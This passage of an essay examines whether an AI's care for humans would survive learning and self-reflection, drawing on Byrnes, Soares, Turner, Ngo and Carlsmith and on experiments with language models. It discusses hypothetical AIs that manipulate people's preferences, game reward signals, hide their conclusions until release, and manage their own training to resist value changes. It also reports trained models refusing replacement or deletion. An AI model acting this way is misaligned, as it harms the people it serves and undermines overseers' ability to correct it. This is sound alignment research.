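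*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) illustrates this with a being called Omega, who offers Byrnes a series of secret bargains. On the first day, Omega will protect 100,000 humans from HIV if Byrnes puts a speck of dust in an alien's eye. He accepts. The bargains get worse each day, and by the tenth he can vaporize a planet of happy aliens to get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, although nobody would ever find out.

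Byrnes compares himself with an AI whose reward depends only on what others can see it do. Each time it breaks a rule without getting caught, it gains something, so it learns to do this more. Byrnes would not learn the same thing from vaporizing the aliens, because thinking about their suffering would feel as immediately unpleasant as stubbing his toe. His reward system would respond this way even though he has never met them and they may not have faces.

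The part of the system that counts them must also have learned to do so, which raises the same problem again. Suppose a man's brain learns to recognize people from their faces and voices. When he reads a letter from his sister, he sees no face and hears no voice. If his brain treated this as a correction, it would gradually learn that nobody is there when he thinks about her, and he would stop caring about her whenever she was away. Byrnes proposes that this recognition system learns only when the senses detect an actual person. At other times it keeps working but stops updating, so the letter can still make the man worry about his sister.

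Nobody has shown that the brain has such a switch, and Byrnes calls his own account oversimplified. He later decided he had overstated the switch's importance. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says pausing updates doesn't by itself make anyone nice and is just as likely to produce phobias. The aliens are protected by a reward that depends on whether Byrnes believes they are happy.

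Copying the switch into an AI would also be difficult because humans can use faces and voices to tell when a person is present, but an AI in a data centre may know people mostly through text. If any text by or about a person could update its idea of whom to care for, it might learn as much from a novel as from a patient's letter. Restricting updates to live video would reduce this risk, but the AI would then learn about people from an unrepresentative sample of their lives.

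### Who counts as someone?

Even a permanent reward for others' welfare doesn't determine who counts as "others". Byrnes worries that an AI might be as indifferent to human welfare as most people are to the welfare of bacteria, or make the opposite mistake and care so much about teddy bears that it gives them resources that could have gone to people.

He thinks humans start with simple innate detectors for things such as faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. These reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria. People differ over creatures in between, such as flies, and a person's view can also change. Someone who sees bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or noticing that their friends have started to care.

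Byrnes has an odder example, which he labels as speculation. The people of ancient Mesopotamia fed and dressed the statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues. He suggests that realistic images seemed alive to adults until some time between about 1300 and 800 BC, when gradual cultural change made them feel as lifeless as they do now. If so, people's social instincts stayed the same but stopped applying to a whole class of objects. An AI could likewise stop caring about humans without any change to the reward its designers wrote.

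People disagree about whether care depends on similarity. If it does, as Millidge predicts, an AI's care for humans could weaken as it learns how unlike them it is. A system trained on human writing might at first represent itself as similar to a person. Later it might learn in detail what it means to have no body, to run as thousands of copies and to survive being switched off. Its representations of itself and of humans would then become less alike, while other AIs would seem increasingly familiar. Millidge says this depends on how the training data portrays AIs and on the training itself.

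A commenter on his essay suspected that the gap would exist from the start, since humans can share each other's pain partly because they have all felt pain. For an AI with no comparable experience, using separate machinery to model humans and itself might be more efficient, which would leave little overlap to generalize from.

Byrnes doesn't think similarity matters in itself. Dogs can be nice to humans and to goats, which look, sound and smell nothing like dogs. People like elephants, and he thinks this has more to do with their faces and movements than with their resemblance to us. Studies of the brain's innate face detector suggest it responds to little more than three dark blobs in an upside-down triangle. If he is right, designers could choose what triggers an AI's care, and could even make it find cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting.

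The study of 52 species described earlier fits either view, because visible features such as a head are also signs of similarity. Byrnes's view better explains why people feel concern for teddy bears, which have faces but aren't otherwise much like people. Millidge's better explains concern for a stranger known only from a written description. Both processes may well operate in humans.

If Byrnes is right, the designers of an AI would have more control, but the risk would remain. A simple detector is easy to fool, by accident or on purpose. If an AI were rewarded whenever it believed that something with a human face was happy, it might find that drawings of smiling faces are much easier to look after than humans. A more sophisticated detector would be harder to fool, but an AI that learns far more than its designers know may still find cases they didn't foresee.

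Some developers might instead hope that social instincts will evolve in a simulated society of AIs. Byrnes objects that these instincts would be about other AIs. When such a system met humans, it might treat them as fellow members, as outsiders or as objects, and he thinks nobody could say in advance which. Another participant in the discussion thought the problem would disappear if the simulated bodies looked like realistic humans, since people readily see minds in animals and even objects. It is plausible that this would help the AIs recognize that humans have minds, but recognition doesn't guarantee care, since people recognize that pigs have minds and still farm them.

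### Caring about all sentient life

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, would have an AI care about all sentient life, meaning everything that can feel. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that such an AI may be easier to build than one that cares about humans alone. His reasoning, as summarized in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, is close to Millidge's: an AI may model others with the same circuitry it uses to model itself. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that his company has raised $3 billion but that little else is known about it, so outsiders can't tell whether he has a method for building such an AI.

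One advantage of the proposal is that the AI doesn't need a rule for picking out humans, because it cares about whatever can suffer. Such a rule might fail in strange cases, like that of a person with an artificial body. The AI would also find it harder to argue itself out of caring about humans, as long as it believed they had feelings.

But Byrnes's objection to Millidge also applies to Sutskever's argument. A learner can use the same circuitry for itself and for others and still be completely indifferent to others, because it can tell whose feelings it is modelling. Sutskever's argument may explain why an AI would understand sentient beings, but it doesn't explain why the AI would want them to do well.

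The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever’s New Playbook for AGI* describes another problem that Patel raised. If most sentient beings are eventually digital, humans will be a minority. Suppose there are ten billion humans and a trillion digital minds, and an AI gives each the same weight. Humans would receive about 1% of its concern. They might still live very well if there was plenty for everyone. But if the land and energy that support one human could support a thousand digital minds, impartial care would give the AI a reason to replace humans. Sutskever accepted that this was a concern and treated care for sentient beings as one of several serious options.

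Human history has no comparable test, because people who care about all sentient beings live in societies that mostly favour humans, and nobody has had the power to act on that care without compromise. An AI with that power might free every farm animal before it helped a single person. Some philosophers would welcome this, but it isn't what most people mean when they ask for an AI that cares about them.

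Byrnes leans towards aiming the AI's care at people, and letting animals benefit because people want them treated well. This would be safer for humans. It would also make the treatment of every other sentient being depend on how much humans care about them, and humans have so far treated some animals, such as chickens, badly.

### Making everyone a friend

Byrnes also considers fixing the friend-or-enemy setting in the AI's version of the human circuit at "friend", so that the AI would never enjoy anyone's suffering. He thinks such an AI would still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims would be reason enough to stop them.

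An AI may need to have an emotion to recognize it in others. If it had no capacity for spite, it might be unable to simulate a spiteful person's feelings and so misread that person. Designers could include a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or find a way for the AI to recognize emotions that doesn't copy the way humans do it.

Fixing this setting would remove one of Byrnes's five ways for sympathy to fail, but it wouldn't help anyone the AI failed to register as a person. An AI that represented humans as part of its surroundings would class them as neither friends nor enemies.

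### Care with better tools

An AI could care about the right beings and still harm them because of what it wants for them. A weak AI with Sympathy Reward could make people happier by cooking a meal or curing a disease. A very powerful one with the same desire could drug everyone, as Byrnes fears, or replace humanity with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

The AI may not even aim at real pleasure. If its reward depends on signs of happiness and distress, it could get more reward by forcing people to smile, or by altering them so that they can't look upset. Programmers could rule out each trick they thought of, but the AI's learning would keep pushing it towards the ones they missed.

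Aiming an AI at people's preferences instead of their pleasure avoids the drugs but creates another problem. Suppose a town wants a clean river, and an AI's goal is to satisfy the residents' preferences by whatever means takes the least effort. Cleaning the river would take 100 units of effort. An early, clumsy version of the AI would need 500 to persuade the residents not to mind the dirt, so it cleans the river. A later version with the same goal could change their minds with three units, so it leaves the river dirty and persuades them instead.

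In the online discussion where Sotala described his kind superintelligence, the other participant named two imitations of niceness that would look genuine in a weak AI. One kind of AI tries to satisfy whatever preferences people have at the time, so when it becomes powerful it gives them preferences that are easy to satisfy. People might even come to value suffering for the glory of their ruler. The other kind tries to satisfy the preferences people started with, so it keeps those preferences fixed forever, including the terrible ones. A weak AI can do little to change people's preferences or stop them from changing, so its behaviour wouldn't show which kind it was.

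Kanwal and Tran argue that people's preferences change over time, and that AI systems that talk to people every day already help shape them. They therefore treat alignment as steering how preferences develop rather than satisfying a fixed list. This describes the situation better, but someone still has to decide which changes are good. For example, an AI changes what a person wants if it helps a shy person become confident, but also if it helps a lonely person to need nobody but the AI.

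Byrnes hopes that pride and respect for norms would hold Sympathy Reward in check. His imagined pessimist replies that the AI could shift society's norms so gradually that it never breaks one, until people accept a life of drugged bliss. His optimist thinks an AI that took pride in respecting people would notice this gradual shift and object to it. The optimist also argues that some strength of Sympathy Reward, between having no effect and overriding everything else, should be useful without dominating the AI's behavior.

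This argument shows that a good setting probably exists for a given AI, but not that it stays good. New abilities could let the AI produce more bliss while its respect for norms stays the same. Designers who found the right balance in a laboratory might have to find it again after every large advance.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a more relaxed view, arguing that an AI's motives can be strange as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. That requires much less than a perfect understanding of human welfare. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't address every worry, such as an AI finding a harmful plan that its scruples happen to permit. An AI that learns more also has to behave safely in more situations, since discovering a new way to influence people puts it in a dangerous situation that it couldn't have met before.

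Millidge, too, expects almost any substitute for human values to break down if an AI optimizes for it hard enough. He would therefore limit how hard it optimizes, without making it much less useful. A commenter doubted that anyone could measure this. Millidge thought some rough method might be possible, and that we are "essentially doomed" without such a limit.

### Freeze the feelings or keep updating them?

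If learning can remove or distort care, one response is to stop some of the learning. Byrnes separates learning what is true from learning what feels good or bad. Someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala knows more but still wants the same things, while someone who tries a new activity and loves it has a new desire. An AI has to keep learning facts to be useful, but its designers could switch off changes to its desires once it seemed to care about people in the right way.

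But the desires would still depend on concepts that keep changing. In the simple agent, care for Ahmed is a weight of 0.4 on "someone eats". Even if the designers freeze that weight, the agent may later learn enough biology to describe the same meal as cells and chemical reactions. If it then stops using the feature "someone", the weight remains but has no effect. Byrnes thinks an AI might respond to such a change by forming new preferences more or less at random, or by disliking everything and doing nothing. It might also build new concepts that start out with no feeling attached, and so become indifferent to people.

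He quotes Wei Dai, who wrote in 2012 that losing faith in God is a mild change of this kind, because a world of people and matter isn't very different from a world of gods, people and matter. A world made only of microscopic particles is much less familiar. Humans who learn physics usually go on loving their children, but they also keep the instincts that gave rise to that love. When people wonder whether some strange future would be good, they imagine it and notice how they feel. An AI with frozen desires and no such instincts would have nothing to check its new concepts against.

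If the designers instead let the AI's desires keep updating, they will need a signal to correct those desires, such as human ratings or a happiness detector. As the AI learns more and invents new technology, it will eventually reach situations where the signal is wrong, and its desires will change to match the signal. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimizes for it. Byrnes's example is an AI that learns to get good ratings from people by kidnapping their families.

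He calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", and a related dilemma applies to moral principles. If designers lock in the belief that torture is wrong, they prevent some moral progress and may make the AI brittle when its understanding changes. If they don't lock it in, they can't predict what the AI will later think about torture.

The switch that Byrnes proposes for humans is a compromise, because it updates only some feelings, and only in some situations. But fear of spiders may persist for a similar reason. If the thought of a spider is enough to cause alarm, the alarm can seem like evidence that the fear is justified, and thousands of harmless spiders may not correct it. A system that protects compassion from bad evidence can also preserve a phobia, so its designers would need to know in advance which feelings to protect.

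One reader thought Byrnes was too pessimistic about how AIs would handle unfamiliar cases. Language models already reason quite sensibly about strange moral questions, using intuitions picked up from human writing and later training. The reader also thought culture explains more of human morality than instinct does. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves and watched them suffer without much concern, so instinctive compassion can't explain why many people now care about strangers on the other side of the world.

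This is a strong point about humans, and it suggests that an AI might learn to extend its care from the same books and arguments that people did. Byrnes replies that innate drives make people want to absorb culture, particularly that of people they admire, so an AI without those drives might understand a moral argument without being moved by it. He also thinks that science fiction is so common online that most strange questions aren't new to a language model. Stories about robots are familiar now, but the modern world would have been new to an ancient Egyptian. Nobody knows how well current models would handle a change that large, because their training data doesn't contain it.

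Byrnes finds both sides of his dilemma unacceptable, and says he used to reject one plan because of the first side and the next because of the second. He now thinks designers will mostly have to keep updating, as people do, and rely on the AI to protect the values that matter to it. He would delay the worst changes by having the AI study the problem and advise humans before anyone builds radically new technology. But he doubts this would delay all of them, since an AI could overturn its own concepts just by thinking carefully about philosophy.

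## Would an AI that examines its own values keep its care for humans?

An AI that thinks carefully about philosophy may ask why it cares about humans, and it might be able to rewrite itself based on its answer. In 2022, Soares argued that its care would probably not survive this, even if the AI started out kind.

### Soares's argument

Soares's argument has four premises. He starts with human ancestors, who had more children if they were kind, presumably because kind people found it easier to form alliances. A creature can also win allies by always being honest, by letting others see how it thinks, or by merging with them completely. An AI that has to cooperate might learn one of these instead of kindness.

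He then points out that human kindness has many details, such as how far people adopt a friend's goals, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. If an AI filled in these details differently, people might not recognize the result as kindness. He adds that empathy may depend on quirks of the brain that an AI might not share, such as using the same machinery to model other people and oneself.

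The reasons so far are reasons not to expect kindness to appear by itself, so they matter less if designers build it in on purpose. A reviewer of shard theory research replied to Soares that engineers don't have to repeat human evolution, because whatever it contributed to kindness is now present in the design of human minds, and engineers could copy that design with ordinary tools. For an AI that already cares about people, most of the argument therefore depends on the last premise, about reflection.

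Soares expects a reflective AI to notice and resolve conflicts and inefficiencies among its motives. For example, it might be kind when thinking about particular people but recommend ruthless strategies when reasoning abstractly about game theory. It may then decide that the game theory is right, remove the kindness, and replace it with other tools that serve the same purpose. Or it may notice that it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. A human who noticed this might try to care about people out of sight as well, but the AI might discard the kindness instead.

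He also gives a human example. Someone enjoys making snide remarks about the other side, but has a slight doubt about it. The pleasure is much stronger than the doubt, and yet after enough reflection the doubt may win. If so, the current strength of an AI's care says little about whether it will last. Soares grants that each of his AI examples is implausible by itself. His general claim is that small differences in how a mind reflects can lead to large differences in what it does. (In the snide person's case, of course, reflection made someone kinder.)

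### 0.51 against 0.49

Whether small differences matter this much depends on how the AI settles conflicts between its motives. Suppose an AI's care is triggered only by people it can see, and the AI decides that this makes no sense. Some of its motives push it towards caring about everyone, and others push it towards caring about no one. Let $s$ be the first group's share of the total strength of these motives.

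If the AI must choose between caring about everyone and caring about no one, it cares about everyone when $s$ is 0.51 and about no one when $s$ is 0.49. If it can compromise by caring about everyone with strength $s$, that small difference in $s$ barely changes how much it cares.

A compromise may not last, though. The AI might return to the question many times, and each time the stronger side might gain influence over how the AI thinks about it. A simple rule for this is

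$$s_{\text{next}} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2}$$

which turns a ratio of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1. The table shows how strongly the AI ends up caring about everyone.

| Share favouring care at the start | AI must choose | AI compromises once | After seven rounds in which the winner gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

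So Soares is right about sensitivity only when the two sides are nearly equal and either the AI has to choose between them or each compromise strengthens the winning side. An AI that starts at 0.80 ends up caring about everyone even if its way of reflecting shifts that number by a few hundredths.

He could reply that an AI will face many such conflicts. If care has a 95% chance of surviving each one, and can't return once lost, its chance of surviving 20 independent conflicts is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. But the conflicts probably wouldn't be independent, because whatever led the AI to settle one in favour of care would tend to do the same in the next. The loss would also be permanent only if the AI couldn't restore its care or didn't want to.

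The AI might also leave the inconsistency alone. Most people know that they care more about an injured dog they can see than about one they read about, and they don't try to change this. One commenter asked Soares what criterion an AI would use to choose between consistent sets of values. His argument doesn't include one, and without it nobody can say how likely the bad outcome is.

### Would the AI want to keep its care?

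An AI might judge a proposed change to its values by the values it already has. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most highly capable systems would try to preserve their current goals. For example, a system whose goal is to make paperclips would predict that fewer will be made if it loses that goal, so it would try to keep it. By the same reasoning, an AI that cares about people should predict that they would be worse off if it stopped caring, and reject any change that would make it stop.

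In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares criticized a proposal for training an AI to want diamonds. One reader took him to be predicting that the AI, after reflecting, would adopt values that produced no actual diamonds, and asked why the part of the AI that wanted diamonds wouldn't oppose the change.

This reply works well for an agent with one goal, but an AI that cares about humans will want other things too. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.7 to finishing its projects and 0.3 to people's welfare. It considers a revision that would remove its care, which would benefit its projects by $G$ and harm people by $L$. Judged by its current values, the revision is worth making if

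$$0.7G > 0.3L$$

With a gain of 10, the left side is 7. If people would lose 30, the right side is 9 and the AI rejects the revision. If they would lose 20, it accepts. In both cases it foresees the harm and gives it the full weight its values assign. Goal preservation protects the AI's values as a whole, so an AI that cares only weakly about people can still accept a revision that harms them if it serves its other goals well enough.

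Whether the AI's care would last also depends on what the AI wants. If someone else's pain is unpleasant to the AI and it wants that unpleasantness to stop, it could help the person, or it could edit out its own reaction, which might take much less effort. The prison guard is tempted to look away for the same reason, but the AI could remove its reaction permanently. If the AI instead wants the *person* to be well, editing out its reaction would do nothing to achieve that.

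Alex Turner, the co-author of shard theory, gives a similar example about friendship. A person who values time with friends could in principle choose a plan that only seems good by that standard, such as daydreaming about them. They don't, because they can see that the plan doesn't involve their friends. Turner thinks trained agents mostly come to value the things that lead to reward, and value reward itself only weakly. If that holds for empathy, an AI would usually have little reason to numb itself. But humans often do look away from suffering, so care that grows from shared distress may be unusually vulnerable to this kind of avoidance.

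### Diamonds and self-knowledge

Turner's fullest account of how a value might survive reflection is the 2022 proposal that Soares criticized. It describes how an AI might learn to want diamonds, which are much simpler than human values. The proposal would succeed if the AI made lots of diamonds, even if it also killed everyone.

Trainers reward a robot for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other things, such as sapphires or chairs, which produces a shard that favours getting to diamonds. Later the robot has to solve mazes and win chess games, with a diamond at the end of each task, so the shard becomes active in most situations. The robot also learns to predict its own behaviour. Turner illustrates this with someone who wants pretzels only when pretzels are nearby. If that person doesn't know this about themselves, they will wrongly predict that they can walk past a bag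 without eating any.

Eventually the AI realizes that further training could make it want diamonds less, which would mean fewer diamonds, so it starts to manage its own training. It tries updates on an isolated copy of itself first, and goes back to an earlier version if its values have drifted.

One of the open questions Turner lists about the story is how to make sure the diamond shard connects to the AI's model of itself, so that other shards can't remove it. For care about humans to be protected in this way, it would have to become active when the AI thinks about its own design, not only when it thinks about people. The AI would also have to be able to predict that a given change would weaken its care, and that care would need enough influence over its planning to stop the change.

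An AI might consider deleting 2% of its network to run faster. The proposal doesn't mention any humans. If the AI's care becomes active only when a person is in view, it may approve the deletion without that care influencing the decision. People make decisions like this too. A woman might compare salaries and rents before accepting a job abroad, and only realize at the airport how rarely she will see her grandmother.

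A value can also survive without much effect on what an AI does. The AI in Turner's story picks up a weak desire for human approval early in training and still has that desire after it has killed everyone.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) offers some evidence that a model's idea of itself affects what it protects. Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models to identify with one of five things: their weights, the running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The training answers defined what "I" referred to and what would end it, but expressed no wish to survive. In the test, a maintainer proposed to replace or end one of these things and asked the model to approve.

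Models trained to identify with their preferences refused to have them replaced 24 percentage points more often than untrained versions did. Those trained to identify with their weights refused to have them deleted 45 points more often. For goals, the increase was only 8 points. Resistance to losing the things a model wasn't trained to identify with fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, so the training hadn't simply made the models more resistant to change in general.

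The models were responding to imagined scenarios, and none of them could modify itself. The training also taught models to identify with whatever preferences they had, so a cruel model would presumably try to stay cruel. Still, the results suggest that developers could strengthen the connection Turner asks about, or create it by accident.

### Before the care is secure

The reviewer who answered Soares's argument thought it applied mainly to the period after the AI has acquired some care but before it endorses that care on reflection. During this period the AI has no settled wish to keep caring, and both its training and its attempts to tidy up its motives may change that care.

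One suggestion is to prevent the AI from modifying itself during this period. Another commenter would keep it in a secure environment where it could only propose improvements, which humans would analyse before trying them. This would give care time to become secure, but the review would be worthless if nobody could understand the AI's proposed redesigns. Turner suggests that once an AI wants to keep its values, developers can simply warn it about dangers it has overlooked.

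Goal preservation has a drawback too, since an AI that protects its care for humans will also protect the mistakes in that care. For example, an AI that cares only about people it can see might resist developers who want to extend its care to everyone else. But if developers wait to secure the care until they have corrected it, the AI may already have lost it. Researchers have struggled to design agents that both preserve their goals and accept correction. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, note that early work failed to find a goal that an agent would preserve and that would lead it to do something useful while leaving it indifferent to being shut down.

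### Does it matter where care came from?

A reflective AI will know that it cares about humans because developers trained it to. It might take this as a reason to stop caring. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines a well-known family of arguments that could lead it to do so.

In an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true (one species of baobab does grow wild there), but you no longer have any justification for it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. Natural selection shaped human values by favouring whatever helped people reproduce, whether or not it was really good. If people would value their children's lives regardless of the moral truth, the fact that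 they do is no evidence of that truth.

Some philosophers argue that evolution would have given humans their moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true, so having them is not evidence that they are true. An AI could make the same argument about its training. Its developers rewarded it for caring about humans, so it would care about them whether or not they mattered.

This argument works much better against a belief than against a desire. Learning that a pill made you like coffee would give you no reason to stop drinking coffee. Similarly, if an AI simply wants people to do well, learning where that desire came from doesn't show that it is mistaken, because a desire isn't a claim about the world. But the AI may also *believe* that humans matter, and care about them partly for that reason. The argument could undermine that part of its care.

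Training also differs from natural selection because developers choose what to reward, often by thinking about what is good. That is more like getting the pill from a botanist who knows where baobabs grow. The AI could object that the developers' own moral judgement evolved, so the same problem applies to that judgement.

An argument that debunked all of an AI's values would be less dangerous than it sounds. As Dale and Saad point out, it would apply equally to any standard for choosing better values. An AI that accepted it would have no more reason to maximize its computing power than to care about people. It would be more dangerous for the AI to debunk only some of its values. If it decided that its care was an artefact of training but never questioned the origin of its drive to finish tasks, its care would do less to restrain that drive.

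Some philosophers argue that the origins of our values undermine only some of them. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence. François Jaquet argues that people's preference for their own species comes from tribal tendencies and is unjustified. An AI that accepted both arguments would still care about every being that can suffer, but would no longer favour humans. As with Sutskever's proposal, people would then risk being outnumbered by digital minds. Dale and Saad add that an AI might take Jaquet's reasoning further and also give up warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

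People who learn that empathy evolved mostly go on feeling it. In the early 1970s, the American geneticist George Price helped work out how natural selection can produce altruism. He then gave his money and possessions to homeless people in London and took some of them in. He had recently converted to Christianity, so it is hard to say how much his research influenced this, but understanding where altruism came from didn't stop him practising it. The human parallel is only partly reassuring, because an AI might be able to delete a feeling that people can't get rid of.

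### Could developers hide the argument?

Dale and Saad think developers would probably fail if they tried to keep debunking arguments out of an AI's training data. The premises appear throughout the sources an AI learns from, and removing them could damage its reasoning about other things. An AI with internet access would find them anyway. It might even notice that someone had hidden the arguments, infer that they must give it a good reason to change its values, and do so.

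Training an AI to ignore debunking arguments is unlikely to work on a very capable system, while training it to accept all of them would quickly make it drop the values its developers wanted. Developers could instead train it to accept only the good ones, but it might learn the wrong way to tell which are good. It might also hide its conclusions until after its release, the way a child in a strict religious family hides her doubts until she leaves home. Dale and Saad also worry that an AI could selectively seek out debunking arguments against values it finds inconvenient, and so drop those values.

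They favour a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views share influence over what the AI does. This resembles the compromise in the earlier example, because an argument against one view would reduce that view's influence but needn't remove it.

Care that depends on a false belief is harder to defend. One reader argued this about training for self-other overlap, saying that a sufficiently capable AI would realize it isn't the same as other people. It might then carry on with its old habits or deliberately undo the training. Another reader objected that this seemed to prove that nobody could align an AI that can modify itself. The first agreed that the argument applied generally, but thought it made alignment harder rather than impossible.

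The general point applies more strongly to some kinds of care than to others. If overlap works by making the AI confuse Bob's interests with its own, then an AI that corrects its factual errors will tend to correct this one. If overlap has only helped produce a desire for Bob to do well, there is no factual error to correct. Nobody has tested which of these the training produces.

### When one simple value replaces several

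An AI might lose its care for humans without deciding that care was a mistake. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent may come to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, where some people who start with many moral intuitions end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare. Someone who used to value honesty for its own sake may conclude that it matters only as a means to welfare, and start lying whenever lying does more good.

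Ngo thinks agents balance simplicity against conservatism, meaning keeping the values they already have. The result may be good or bad for humans. An AI that values human morality and cooperation with other AIs might come to value benevolence towards all agents. One that values emotional connection with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value gaining influence over them. Users might be unable to tell these two AIs apart for a long time.

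A value that doesn't fit the new principle could also be lost. If an AI combines nine of its ten values into one principle, the tenth looks disproportionately complicated, and further training may drop it. Care for humans, a single species with its own oddities, could easily be that tenth value.

A commenter objected that an agent that values X, Y and Z for their own sake has no reason to switch to valuing a simple W just because W generates all three. Ngo replied that separate values often give no clear answer when they conflict, and that a capable mind will want to fix parts of its thinking that don't make sense. That is a reasonable motive, but another commenter noted that people can also resolve a conflict by following their intuition and adding an exception. Experienced chess players learn this way, as their rules gradually become finer and less explicit. An AI that did the same would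 have much less reason to discard any of its values.

Ngo expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than humans. Brains have to simplify because they have little room and little data, whereas an artificial network can keep a complicated set of values. He also calls the whole idea speculative.

The most worrying part may be the timing, because an AI might have no occasion to systematize its values until it is in a new situation with far more options. Ngo compares such an AI to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. Tests run before the AI does this thinking would show real care, because it wouldn't yet have reconsidered that care.

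### Honesty and schmonesty

If reflection is likely to change an AI's values at least slightly, it matters how much change humans can tolerate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argued that an AI's motives can be strange as long as its behaviour is safe, thinks this depends on what the motives lead the AI to do. He accepts that if a superintelligence pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could, it would leave a world with almost nothing people value. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power.

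Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The second AI may still be safe, because schmonesty may also agree with honesty in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Two honest people would also disagree about some bizarre cases. Carlsmith compares this to a program that labels new photographs of cats correctly even though its concept of a cat differs slightly from the human one. That difference could matter much more if the program tried to create the most catlike thing possible.

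On this view, an AI's refusal to harm people works as a filter that removes some options before the AI chooses among the rest. Reflection could alter the filter slightly without causing disaster. Carlsmith also doubts that intelligent agents face much pressure to make their values perfectly consistent. A person who wants to succeed usually gains more from a course in public speaking than from removing contradictions in their preferences. If Carlsmith is right, an AI may revise its values for consistency less than Soares fears.

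But a filter, unlike a goal, doesn't give an AI a reason to preserve it. Carlsmith explains that an agent with a rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if this will cause it to tell five lies later. Accepting a revision that removes the rule isn't a lie, so the rule gives the agent no reason to refuse. This is partly what Carlsmith wants, since he hopes AIs will let humans change their values. But the rule's survival then depends on who controls the revisions. If the AI controls them, it may remove a rule that gets in the way of its other goals, unless it has another rule against changing itself without permission.

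Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives. He hopes that somewhat less capable AIs will follow instructions well enough to help humans find something better.

### Early tests of reflective stability

Lucassen and colleagues ran some of the first experiments on whether language models would revise inconsistent preferences. They thought that AIs managing long projects would need to get better at abandoning failing plans, and that an AI with this habit might eventually reconsider its highest goals too.

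To test the habit, they told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to start by factoring quadratic equations that only the quadratic formula would solve. They interrupted the models at intervals to ask whether to change method. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, while GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern.

They then asked both models to choose between pairs of cards in the game Dominion. Sometimes a model preferred card A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone could exploit such a cycle by charging the model a small fee for each trade until it had its original card back and less money. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5, and when the researchers pointed one out, GPT-4 always chose to remove it.

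In 2024 this was a reasonable hint that more capable models would be quicker to remove inconsistencies from their preferences, but it is weak evidence about whether they would keep their care for humans. Players value cards because the cards help them win, so a cycle in those preferences is a mistake about the game, and a model can correct it without changing anything it wants for its own sake. Both models are also far behind current ones.

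Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six newer models a more open task. Each started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that guide a model's behaviour. The model could write a new prompt, test it in conversations, adopt it and repeat, or declare that it was finished. Over 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts, even in a GPT-4o run of more than 100 revisions. When the models had no assigned goal, none wrote prompts that mentioned dominating or deceiving people.

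Whether a model stopped revising depended mostly on the model. Two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, but GPT-4o did so in only 11%. One of GPT-4o's revisions mainly replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", but GPT-4o described it as a great advance in empathy.

The instructions had more effect on whether the prompts mentioned people at all. When Stroganov told the models to make themselves happier, the final prompt in eight of 18 runs no longer described any user to help. There is little reason to mention people in a prompt about one's own contentment, and the models hadn't become hostile to them.

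Stroganov measured what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved. The weights also stayed the same, so it isn't very surprising that the network that wrote the first prompt was still mentioning honesty in the hundredth. An AI that could change its weights might remove both the description of its values in the prompt and the source of those values in the weights.

Another experiment suggests that a value's history affects how firmly a model holds it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared models that ended up with similar political preferences after two stages of training. Those that already had a clear preference after the first stage were generally less likely to flip under pressure while answering than those that had started out neutral. The pressure came from the experimenters and the preferences concerned American political parties, so the experiment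 didn't test reflection or care. But if care behaves similarly, two AIs could describe their concern for humans in the same words, yet one could give it up under much less pressure than the other.

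## What do experiments on language models show so far?

Language models can describe concern for people fluently whether or not it affects what they do, so researchers have also studied how models behave when helping someone means giving something up. Most of these experiments are economic games, and they test only mild forms of power, capability growth and reflection. Researchers represent reflection with a few paragraphs of reasoning, capability growth with a larger or newer model, and power usually with a job title in the prompt.

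### Thinking before giving

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a public goods game once per trial. Four players start with 100 points each, and each player either keeps the points or puts them into a project that doubles all contributions and splits the total equally. Contributing therefore lowers a player's own total by 50 points and raises each other player's by 50. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while its o1 model, which reasons at length before answering, contributed in 20.

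They made the same comparison in four model families and two other games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives double. In the dictator game, the model divides 100 points with a partner who has no points and no say in the split. The first number in each cell is for the model without extended reasoning, and the second is for the model with it.

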